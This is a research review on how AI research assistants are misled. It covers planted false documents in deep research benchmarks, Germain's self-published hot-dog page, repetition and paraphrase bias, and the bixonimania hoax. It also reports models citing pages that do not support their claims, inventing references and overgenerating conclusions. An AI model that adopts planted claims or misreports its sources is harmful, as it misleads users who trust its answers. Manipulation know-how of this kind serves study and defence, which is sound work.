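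GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every run, but with the false document present it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It collected a complete set of records in only 16 runs, compared with 45 without it. Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent retrieved records that contradicted the false answer but gave that answer anyway.

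The false document also had the advantage of being the only one that answered the question directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report stating the correct answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document still present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. The hospital software company's press release has a similar advantage because it gives a figure of 40%, while the evidence against that figure might be scattered across several hospitals' waiting-time tables.

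One false document can decide an answer even when several sources support the truth. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built fictional websites where several independent articles supported each true claim, but no single article contained the complete answer to a question. Placing one false article at the top of the first search results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the agent barely searched more than it had without that article. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%. The human sample was small, and GPT-5 is an old model, but the result suggests that a careful reader could have solved most of these tasks.

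The same reliance on whatever is retrieved can also improve answers. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how researchers gave models relevant summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

### Two defences

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first adds instructions to the user's question before the research begins. Under these instructions, the agent should treat what it retrieves as unverified and rely on an important claim only if it has a primary source or "independent reliable sources that do not appear to repeat the same unsupported claim". The second is another agent, running on the same model, that checks the finished report. It searches for evidence on each important claim and corrects,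 qualifies or removes those that fail the check.

Without a defence, the adoption rate was between 60% and 76%, depending on the model. The instructions reduced it to between 37% and 57%, and the checking agent to between 20% and 58%. Using both worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and the lowest rate was 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57% with the instructions, 58% with the checking agent and 62% with both. With about 100 reports in each condition, a difference of four or five points could easily be chance, so using both probably didn't make things worse for this model, but it didn't help either.

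A likely reason is that the checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, including the false documents. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it sometimes retrieved them again and accepted them. Each task had up to three false documents available, each apparently from a different institution, so an agent could use one to corroborate another. The instructions warn against this, but to follow them, the agent has to recognize that two differently worded documents have the same origin.

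Specific instructions can work better than general ones. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two versions that told the model to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 and 67. But those versions describe the kind of misleading document that the benchmark uses, and a user who already knew what to look for would have little need for the instruction.

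### Susceptibility and frequency

Zhu and colleagues measured susceptibility, meaning how often an assistant adopts a false conclusion when a document supporting that conclusion is available. The 54.7% does not estimate how often deep research reports are wrong, because the researchers wrote the documents to fit each question closely and put them where the systems would probably find them.

Estimating how often this happens in practice would also require knowing how often such false documents turn up across research questions in general, which nobody has measured. If one question in 50 had a false document this well suited to it, and assistants adopted the document's conclusion 54.7% of the time, about 1% of reports would be wrong for this reason. The share could be much higher on a topic where the same page recurs across many related questions.

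Whether an agent can find a rebuttal also depends on the kind of falsehood. If somebody has just invented a keyword for Gaussian 23, probably no web page says that the program lacks it, so an agent looking for a rebuttal would find nothing. Journalists and fact-checkers have often written about falsehoods that have circulated for a while. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

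This may be an improvement on a year earlier, when Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported a finding by the rating company NewsGuard that chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the rate of August 2024. Between August 2024 and that report, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions.

### Questions with only one page

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first in an invented South Dakota contest. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating this as fact within 24 hours. He also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's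 AI Overview named two of the invented officers.

Germain had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data on searches for the hot dog topic is a flat line. The trick became harder once other pages existed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his own page, a few blog posts and his BBC article had by then mentioned the first contest. The BBC article explained that the contest was invented. This is only his guess about one failed attempt, but if he is right, the debunking strengthened the claim it debunked, as some critiques of the Hawthorne effect may have done.

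These tests show that a single page can be enough to decide an assistant's answer, even when the page praises its own author. Germain picked subjects that nobody else had written about, so the tests don't show how often this happens or how well the assistants weigh conflicting evidence. The assistants' fault was presenting the claim without saying that it came only from Germain's website. An ordinary search engine would probably have returned the same page, but the reader would have seen whose site it was.

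People have better reasons to ask about other subjects that few pages cover, such as a small company's product. Germain says he found AI answers about health products and personal finance that relied on material the sellers had published. He also mentions a study in which, in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and cited a list where a company ranked itself first. He doesn't name the study in the interview, so the figure is hard to check. Gizmodo reports that Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and that sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from results. The policy change might remove deliberate manipulation, but it wouldn't supply a second source on the hospital software.

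### Before and after a fact check

Breaking news can also leave an assistant with few reliable pages to draw on. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake or mislabeled images circulating online. It asked the same questions before and after publishing its own article on each claim or image, and counted 39 major errors in five months.

Each article in effect added one accurate document to the web, and some chatbots then corrected their answers and cited the article. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash had said a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was genuine. After the article on that picture appeared, Full Fact listed an error only from Grok. Four models had accepted as genuine an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly taken during the Artemis II moon mission, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did so after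 the article on it appeared.

Something other than Full Fact's article may have changed the answers. Other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime, and chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Most of the cases involved images or video, so a chatbot also had to recognize the image or video before any article could help. Full Fact sent its questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps most people use. And because it chose claims that were already misleading people, its results are weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions.

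Full Fact used more ordinary questions in a second project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, and many answers were accurate. But chatbots repeatedly gave outdated information as current, or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could make either mistake by relying on a single accurate page about the wrong year or place, much like the agents that Zhang and colleagues misled with true documents.

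## Whether language models count copies as confirmation

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, one false document often decided an assistant's answer, and further documents with the same conclusion added little on average. Copies should therefore matter most when a model gives the first report little weight or has conflicting evidence. Researchers have tested both situations, following earlier experiments on people.

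### How people treat reports with one origin

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had participants read several articles that agreed on a claim. In some cases the articles relied on different primary sources, and in others they all relied on the same one. Participants were about equally confident in the claim either way, even right after saying that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

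In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann had participants estimate an unknown number from several reports, so that the estimates could be compared with a correct answer. In one condition, the first report was a single signal, and each of the others was the average of that signal and a new one. If the four signals are 100, 20, 20 and 20, for example, the reports are 100, 60, 60 and 60. Averaging the reports gives 70, but working back to the signals and averaging those gives 40. Many participants overcounted the first signal in this way, although most had the arithmetic skills to avoid it. Drawing their attention to the underlying signals had a large effect on their estimates.

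Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, argued that participants often can't tell whether primary sources are independent. Participants did give more weight to a consensus based on several primary sources than to one based on a single source when the experimenters emphasized that the sources were independent.

In these experiments, a reader has to notice that reports share an origin, know that this reduces the support they give, and weigh them accordingly. The participants in *The Illusion of Consensus* knew that independence mattered but didn't weigh the articles accordingly. Many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants seem to have had trouble at an earlier stage, since a hint about the shared signal helped them.

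Repetition alone can also persuade people, whether or not they think about sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites psychological studies in which repeating a statement just once made people rate it as more accurate, sometimes even when it came from a low-credibility source. No experiment described below gave people and language models the same task, so the results don't show which of them handles copies better.

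### Three reports of one sentence

Metales and colleagues invented people and facts about them, so that the models they tested could not already know the answers. Each report paired a single sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", with the name of an outlet. The models had to act as fact-checkers and answer "True" or "False". The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

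| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
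| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three identical reports, with a table listing their shared source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of these claims. Three copies had a large effect on the two smallest models. Llama 3.2 switched from rejecting to accepting 52 claims, and phi4 did so for 55. Neither model switched from accepting to rejecting any claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so copies could hardly make a difference.

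Gemini 2.5 Pro's smaller rise was not statistically significant, because with copies it accepted 22 claims it had rejected on one report but rejected 12 it had accepted. The effect was much larger when the model could also answer "Unsure". It then answered "True" to 11% of the claims with one report and 59% with three copies, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance with 80 claims. Requiring a yes-or-no answer had hidden much of the effect, because the model accepted many claims on one report that it would otherwise have left open.

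These results are limited evidence about current research assistants because of the models tested. The huge jumps come from the two small models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and phi4 with 14 billion, which both ran in compressed versions. The Gemini models come from an older generation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the least reasoning its settings allow.

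Accepting more claims when three reports make them also isn't obviously a mistake. Three reporters who had each checked where Ta Tasken was born might write the same short sentence. Bara proved that a reader can't in general tell copies from independent reports by reading them, so some increase in confidence would be reasonable. A rise from 6% to 71% still seems excessive, but the clearest evidence that a model counts copies as confirmation comes from the conditions that reveal that the reports share a source.

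The models responded to different features of the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it apparently responded to the number of outlets. Phi4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely responded to the number of outlets, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. In the hospital example, it might therefore be more likely to accept the clinic's count from the news site that rewrote the press release than from the sites that reprinted it, although none of them checked the count.

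Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. It may have treated so many identical reports as suspicious. phi4 also accepted fewer claims, 55% instead of 90%, when the three identical reports were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News rather than invented outlets, possibly because rival news organizations would rarely publish exactly the same sentence independently.

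Copies had less effect on claims that contradicted well-known facts. Phi4 accepted 7% of these claims with no reports and 24% with three copies. A model's existing knowledge seems to protect it somewhat, but can't help with subjects it knows nothing about, such as a small company's product.

### Telling a model that reports share a source

Metales and colleagues added a note to some prompts saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source, so the model didn't have to notice this itself. If the model understood why this mattered and weighed the reports correctly, it should have given three copies the same weight as one report, as Shao and colleagues calculated for perfect copies.

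Llama 3.2 and phi4 did not do this. They accepted 74% and 82% of the claims with the note, compared with 6% and 21% when given one report. These models either lack the knowledge that a shared source matters or don't use it. The experiment can't show which, because it didn't include a question testing for that knowledge. Llama 3.2 did respond somewhat to a table listing the original source of each report, but phi4 did not. For such models, removing copies from the evidence is more promising than labeling them.

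Gemini 2.5 Flash evidently could use the information in the note, but not reliably. The note reduced its acceptance to 79% with three copies and to 20% with ten, but had little effect when the reports used different wording.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims when given a single report with no note, but none when two copies and the note were added. Correctly labeled copies should not make a claim less credible than the original report alone. With the note, the model also rejected all the true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story.

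Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers attached a false note that the three copies were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 69% of the claims, compared with 76% without any note. If the model had been counting sources, the note should have raised its confidence. When the researchers labeled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, again well below the 64% for one report. Only notes that gave the model a reason to doubt a claim had the expected effect.

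The gap between 64% and 0% probably exaggerates this caution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims with one report and for all of them with the labeled copies, which is a fairly small difference. The note may only have pushed the model toward "False" when it would otherwise have answered "Unsure" but had to choose. Even so, a system that forces this choice could reject true news because of a correct note about its source.

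### Repetition against a more credible source

Schuster and colleagues tested what happens when sources disagree, whereas the fact-checking experiment gave the models no evidence against the claims. They gave 13 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that differed in one fact about an invented person, building or other subject, and asked them to choose the right value. The researchers first measured how likely each model was to choose each value without any sources, and then how much this changed when they attributed the tables to different sources.

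The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against a social media claim and varied how that claim appeared.

| Form of the social media claim | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 percentage points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 percentage points |
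| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 percentage points |

In both conditions with a repeated table, all 13 models came to prefer the social media claim, but they kept their preference for the government source when a single table named two users. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared and only slightly to how many people made the claim. This is backwards, because a second user might add some support, while the same user posting the same table again adds none.

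Llama 3.2's results depended on the task. Schuster and colleagues tested the same 3-billion-parameter version as Metales and colleagues and found that it preferred a claim repeated by one social media user. In the fact-checking test, however, it accepted none of the claims that a single outlet repeated three times. A slight preference is enough to choose between two values, but calling a claim true may require more. Repetition may therefore influence an assistant comparing conflicting reports more than the fact-checking test suggests.

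Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources. These models failed to weigh the evidence correctly even though the instruction had told them that repetition should not count.

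Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, to answer questions with a repeated table as the original model did when the table appeared only once. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% when a government source disagreed with a social media user. It also worked for kinds of sources not used in training. Small models can evidently learn to ignore repeated text, but the repeated tables were identical, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to recognize five differently worded versions of a press release as a single source.

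### Paraphrases compared with different documents

Copies on the web often differ in wording, and an assistant usually finds some pages that aren't copies as well. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared paraphrased copies with different pages, using contested yes-or-no questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For 200 questions, Naphade determined each model's initial answer and then gave the model up to ten documents that opposed it, which were either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page.

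| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in all four models, and Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. But paraphrases had this advantage only as the number of documents grew. With one or two documents, different ones changed more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. When a model changed its answer, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

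This pattern suggests that paraphrases may have changed more answers than different pages did partly because the sets of paraphrases were often larger. The questions averaged only about four or five web pages on each side, whereas a model can produce ten paraphrases of any page. Naphade doesn't report how many pages each set contained. Nobody traced the origins of the different pages either, so some may have shared a source. The experiment shows that paraphrases can be very persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that models prefer them to independent support.

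The advantage of paraphrases shrank when the model started with one document on each side. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to additional distinct documents than to paraphrases, but the smaller models did not do so consistently. This gives an assistant some reason to look for opposing evidence even when its first results all agree.

Naphade also tried a version of the removal test. Llama 3.1 70B had to name the document whose removal would change its answer most. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed roughly 11% of the time. A user who asks a model like this which source its conclusion depends on will therefore usually get the wrong answer, and finding the right one requires removing the sources and seeing how the conclusion changes.

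### Two papers from one trial

Papers from one clinical trial are harder to handle than copies, because each may contain new results. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models could recognize that two papers came from the same trial and whether they took this into account. The researchers built 14 sets of evidence, each about one medical claim, and used trial registrations and publication records to establish which papers came from the same trial.

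One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The initial evidence was the main paper from the STRIVE trial. The two possible additions were a later analysis of the STRIVE data and the main paper from ARISE, a separate trial. In the recognition task, the researchers showed the model both additions and asked it to identify the independent one. They did this ten times, five in each order. The weighing task began without any record of the recognition task. The researchers showed the model the initial evidence and one addition, then asked it to assess the claim and indicate whether the addition was independent corroboration.

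In the original test of shared trials, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of the three claims. But when it was given only the later paper from the same trial, it wrongly marked that paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. In 45 attempts across nine claims, it correctly treated an exact repeat of a passage, or the absence of new evidence, as adding nothing.

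GPT-5.5 could therefore notice a shared trial when asked. It could also follow the rule. For one of the three claims, the researchers told it either that the new paper came from the same trial or, more generally, how to treat dependent studies, and either one eliminated the error in all five attempts. Its main problem was that it did not check for a shared trial and apply the rule without being prompted.

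The researchers also showed the model study identifiers and instructed it to combine evidence from the same trial before judging the claim. On two further claims, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still credited the independent trial every time. With a general instruction to distrust additional papers, it would probably have credited that trial less reliably.

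The four smaller models had different problems:

| Model | Recognizing the independent trial | Treating the paper from the same trial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Correct in all ten attempts for each of three claims | Wrong in all valid attempts for two claims; no valid answers for the third |
| Ministral 3 8B | Correct in all ten attempts for one claim; half the answers invalid for the other two | Wrong in all five attempts for the claim it fully recognized |
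| Gemma 3 4B | Correct in five of ten attempts for each claim | Not comparable, because it never fully passed the recognition task |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct in five of ten attempts for each claim | Not comparable, because it never fully passed the recognition task |

Gemma and Llama could not reliably detect the shared trial. They got five out of ten, the same score a model would get by always choosing the addition in the same position. Qwen could detect it, but marked the paper as independent even when the researchers supplied the relationship or the rule. Grouping did not help Qwen either. Its failure is more serious than GPT-5.5's because it persisted after the model had all the necessary information.

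The results for GPT-5.5 are striking, but the original test covered only three claims about shared trials, and repeating each question five times didn't add new cases. The test mainly measured whether the model marked a paper as independent corroboration, not how much its confidence in the claim rose. GPT-5.5 might have interpreted "independent" more loosely than the researchers did, for example as support from a separate publication. That would fit with the model correcting its answers once the rule was stated. Even so, a reader would come away with the wrong number of supporting trials.

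### Why a model may not use what it can check

When models recognize a shared trial but don't act on it, this may be part of a more general weakness. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models respond to answers supplied by tools, documents or users. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve models on eight kinds of problem. They used separate trials to test whether a model could judge a proposed answer correctly and whether it would adopt that answer.

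The models often adopted answers they had correctly rejected, doing so in 93% to 100% of such cases on logic problems and up to 99.4% on scientific problems. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid answer when asked to check it, then adopted all of them when solving the problems. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that models used documents they had judged misleading, but the answers here were objectively right or wrong.

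Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of new evidence with a simple equation. For two possible answers, it gives

new log-odds = *w* × initial log-odds + effect of the evidence.

The initial log-odds show how strongly the model favors one answer before seeing the evidence, and *w* is the weight that initial preference keeps in the update. Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. On arithmetic problems, the researchers measured values of *w* between 0.20 and 0.65.

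For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a faulty calculator might report 137. Suppose a model initially assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137. With *w* = 1, the report would have to favor 137 by more than nine to one to reverse that preference. With *w* = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to one, so a report favoring 137 by 2.5 to one would be enough. This may help explain why one document can determine a model's answer even when there was good reason to doubt the document.

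In the same experiments, repeated evidence had diminishing effects, so several messages together moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. This limits the damage copies can do, but a model that gives less weight to every later message will still overrate copies and may underrate independent evidence.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can represent information without using it. Kawada and Kellis found internal activity in a Llama model that represented whether a proposed answer was valid, but changing that activity had almost no effect on the model's decision. A similar change in a Gemma model did affect its decision. Better training might therefore help models use what they represent, though the researchers tested how models check answers, not whether they recognize shared sources.

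### Whole assistants

The experiments so far gave models a few reports directly. A research assistant instead collects hundreds of passages and uses only some of them, so repetition could also affect which evidence reaches its answer. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this in six deep research agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, using 100 tasks chosen because they tended to produce errors.

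The researchers divided the retrieved documents into 15-sentence passages and grouped those with similar meanings into clusters. They counted a cluster as used if at least one of its passages supported something the agent wrote. To avoid comparing useful material with irrelevant pages, they looked only at the quarter of clusters most relevant to each task. The agents ignored 83.6% of the small clusters and 74.4% of the large ones. The difference ranged from 6.4 to 12.4 percentage points across all six systems.

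Zhan and colleagues use the term "Homogeneity Bias" for agents' tendency to favor material that appears repeatedly. If an assistant has this bias, a lone study with contrary results would be at a disadvantage before the assistant began to weigh it.

However, the method would produce a difference like this even if the agents had no preference for repeated material. A cluster counts as used if an agent uses any one of its passages, and larger clusters have more passages. If an agent uses each passage with a probability of 10%, regardless of how many similar ones there are, a cluster of one passage has a 10% chance of counting as used and a cluster of four has a 34% chance. A fairer comparison would account for the number of passages in each cluster.

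The clusters also don't show whether passages share an origin, and an agent would be right to give more attention to a finding that several independent studies report. So the results show that agents were more likely to draw on subjects with more retrieved text, but not that they mistook copies for confirmation.

Using several agents doesn't remove the problem if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sharing one misleading feed often agreed on claims the feed did not establish, and that more than half of these claims survived a majority vote or a review by another model.

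## How claims change when AI answers are reused

Suppose the hospital manager asks an assistant to summarize the software company's press release and pastes the summary into an article on her hospital's website. A year later, another manager's assistant finds that article. The 40% figure was the company's own count at one clinic over one month, but the second manager may read it as a general fact about hospitals, backed by the hospital that published it. The claim can change when the first assistant summarizes it, when the manager publishes the summary and when the second assistant retrieves it.

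### What a summary leaves out

A summary of the release might say that scheduling software cuts waiting times by 40%. This wording leaves out the clinic and turns a past result into a present-tense claim about all scheduling software.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers called a conclusion "generalized" if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

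Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarize them, 65 of its summaries contained one. When it was also told to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Llama 3.3 70B did even worse, but summaries by three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Experts who had summarized the full articles for a medical digest did not generalize significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

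The measure is strict, because changing "reduced" to "reduces" is enough to count. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so some of the 80 summaries may not be misleading.

The models in that test all date from March 2025 or earlier. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examined a newer one, ChatGPT-5, which preferred unquantified general statements for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. That study examined how models judge such sentences, not how they summarize, so it can't show whether newer models overgeneralize as often. It suggests that the preference behind the problem had not disappeared.

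This resembles Greenberg's citation transmutation, in which a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone, except that the clinic's count was never a hypothesis. Its scope grows instead, as happened with the opioid letter once authors stopped mentioning that the patients were in hospital. An assistant can do this in one sentence, without a chain of papers. Anyone who compared the summary with the press release would notice the change immediately, so the simplest protection is to keep "at one clinic, according to the company" with the figure.

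### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

To make that comparison, a reader needs a citation that leads to the right page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions from two benchmarks. A program extracted every citation from the models' reports and fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim.

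For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. All its links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload.

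The study's scoring may explain some of the fall. If an assistant writes three sentences and puts a citation after the last, the program checks whether the cited page supports all three. A model that cites once per paragraph therefore scores badly even if each citation is right for the sentence it follows. Reports based on more searching might contain more sentences without their own citation, which would lower the score without any change in how accurately the model reads. The fall of 62 percentage points seems too large for scoring to explain all of it, but the study doesn't separate this effect from a real loss of accuracy.

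Dead links are a smaller problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave for one set of research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open, and between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. The researchers took a missing copy to mean that the page probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate, and OpenAI's had 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but that is doubtful because a real page that nobody archived also counts as invented.

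Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks links, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

Two more of Greenberg's terms partly fit these faults. A working link to a page that doesn't address the claim is a dead end citation, and a link to a page that says something different is citation diversion. Onweller and colleagues combine the two in one score, which also counts a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain, so the score can't show which is more common. Neither term covers an invented link, because both apply only to papers that exist.

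### Invented references in published papers

The next step is publication. An overgeneralized sentence in the manager's article looks like any other, so it would be very hard to count how many such sentences people publish. Invented references are easier to count because readers can check whether a cited paper exists. An author who cites a nonexistent paper can't have read it, so these references also give some idea of how much unchecked AI text gets into print.

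Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. They searched for each reference's title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references also fail such a search, so they used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% in SSRN (social science working papers). By extending the trend to December, they estimated that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

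A Columbia University team published a much lower estimate in *The Lancet*. The team found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million from PubMed Central, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

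The Columbia figure for the end of 2025 works out to about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive a few months earlier. According to Practical Neurology, the Columbia audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and many invented references presumably have none. Zhao and colleagues could catch those, but their estimate may include real works that became harder to match for other reasons. The true rate is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Both studies found a steep rise from the middle of 2024, when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear in large numbers. The Columbia team could not determine the cause and also mentions misconduct and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible explanations.

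Other counts fall between these two or concern particular fields. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 of these, or 1.6% of all the publications screened, had an invalid reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 references confirmed as invented at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

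Existing checks miss many of these references, though how many is disputed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. This second figure covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it excludes any manuscript that an editor rejected because of its references.

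Naddaf and Quill quote a political science editor who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month for fake references. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch a large share before publication. Publishers rarely correct papers already in print. At the time of the Columbia audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

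An invented reference is an unusually clear case of claim amplification because it makes a claim look better supported when no source exists. Most of these papers contained only one or two invented references, so a reader who checked a few entries would probably find nothing wrong.

### A disease with no patients

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how language models acquire information. She describes the experiment to Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She used the word in a few blog posts, then posted preprints about the condition, which was supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The lead author worked at a nonexistent university, the text stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship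 Enterprise.

Even so, chatbots eventually suggested bixonimania when Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

The disease also got into a medical journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), a real condition that causes dark circles around the eyes. They call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and add that research on the mechanism is underway. Patients with more severe dark circles did report more screen time, so the invented disease appears next to real data that seem to fit it. An assistant that retrieved this paper could easily mistake it for independent evidence, although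 all its claims about bixonimania come from the hoax.

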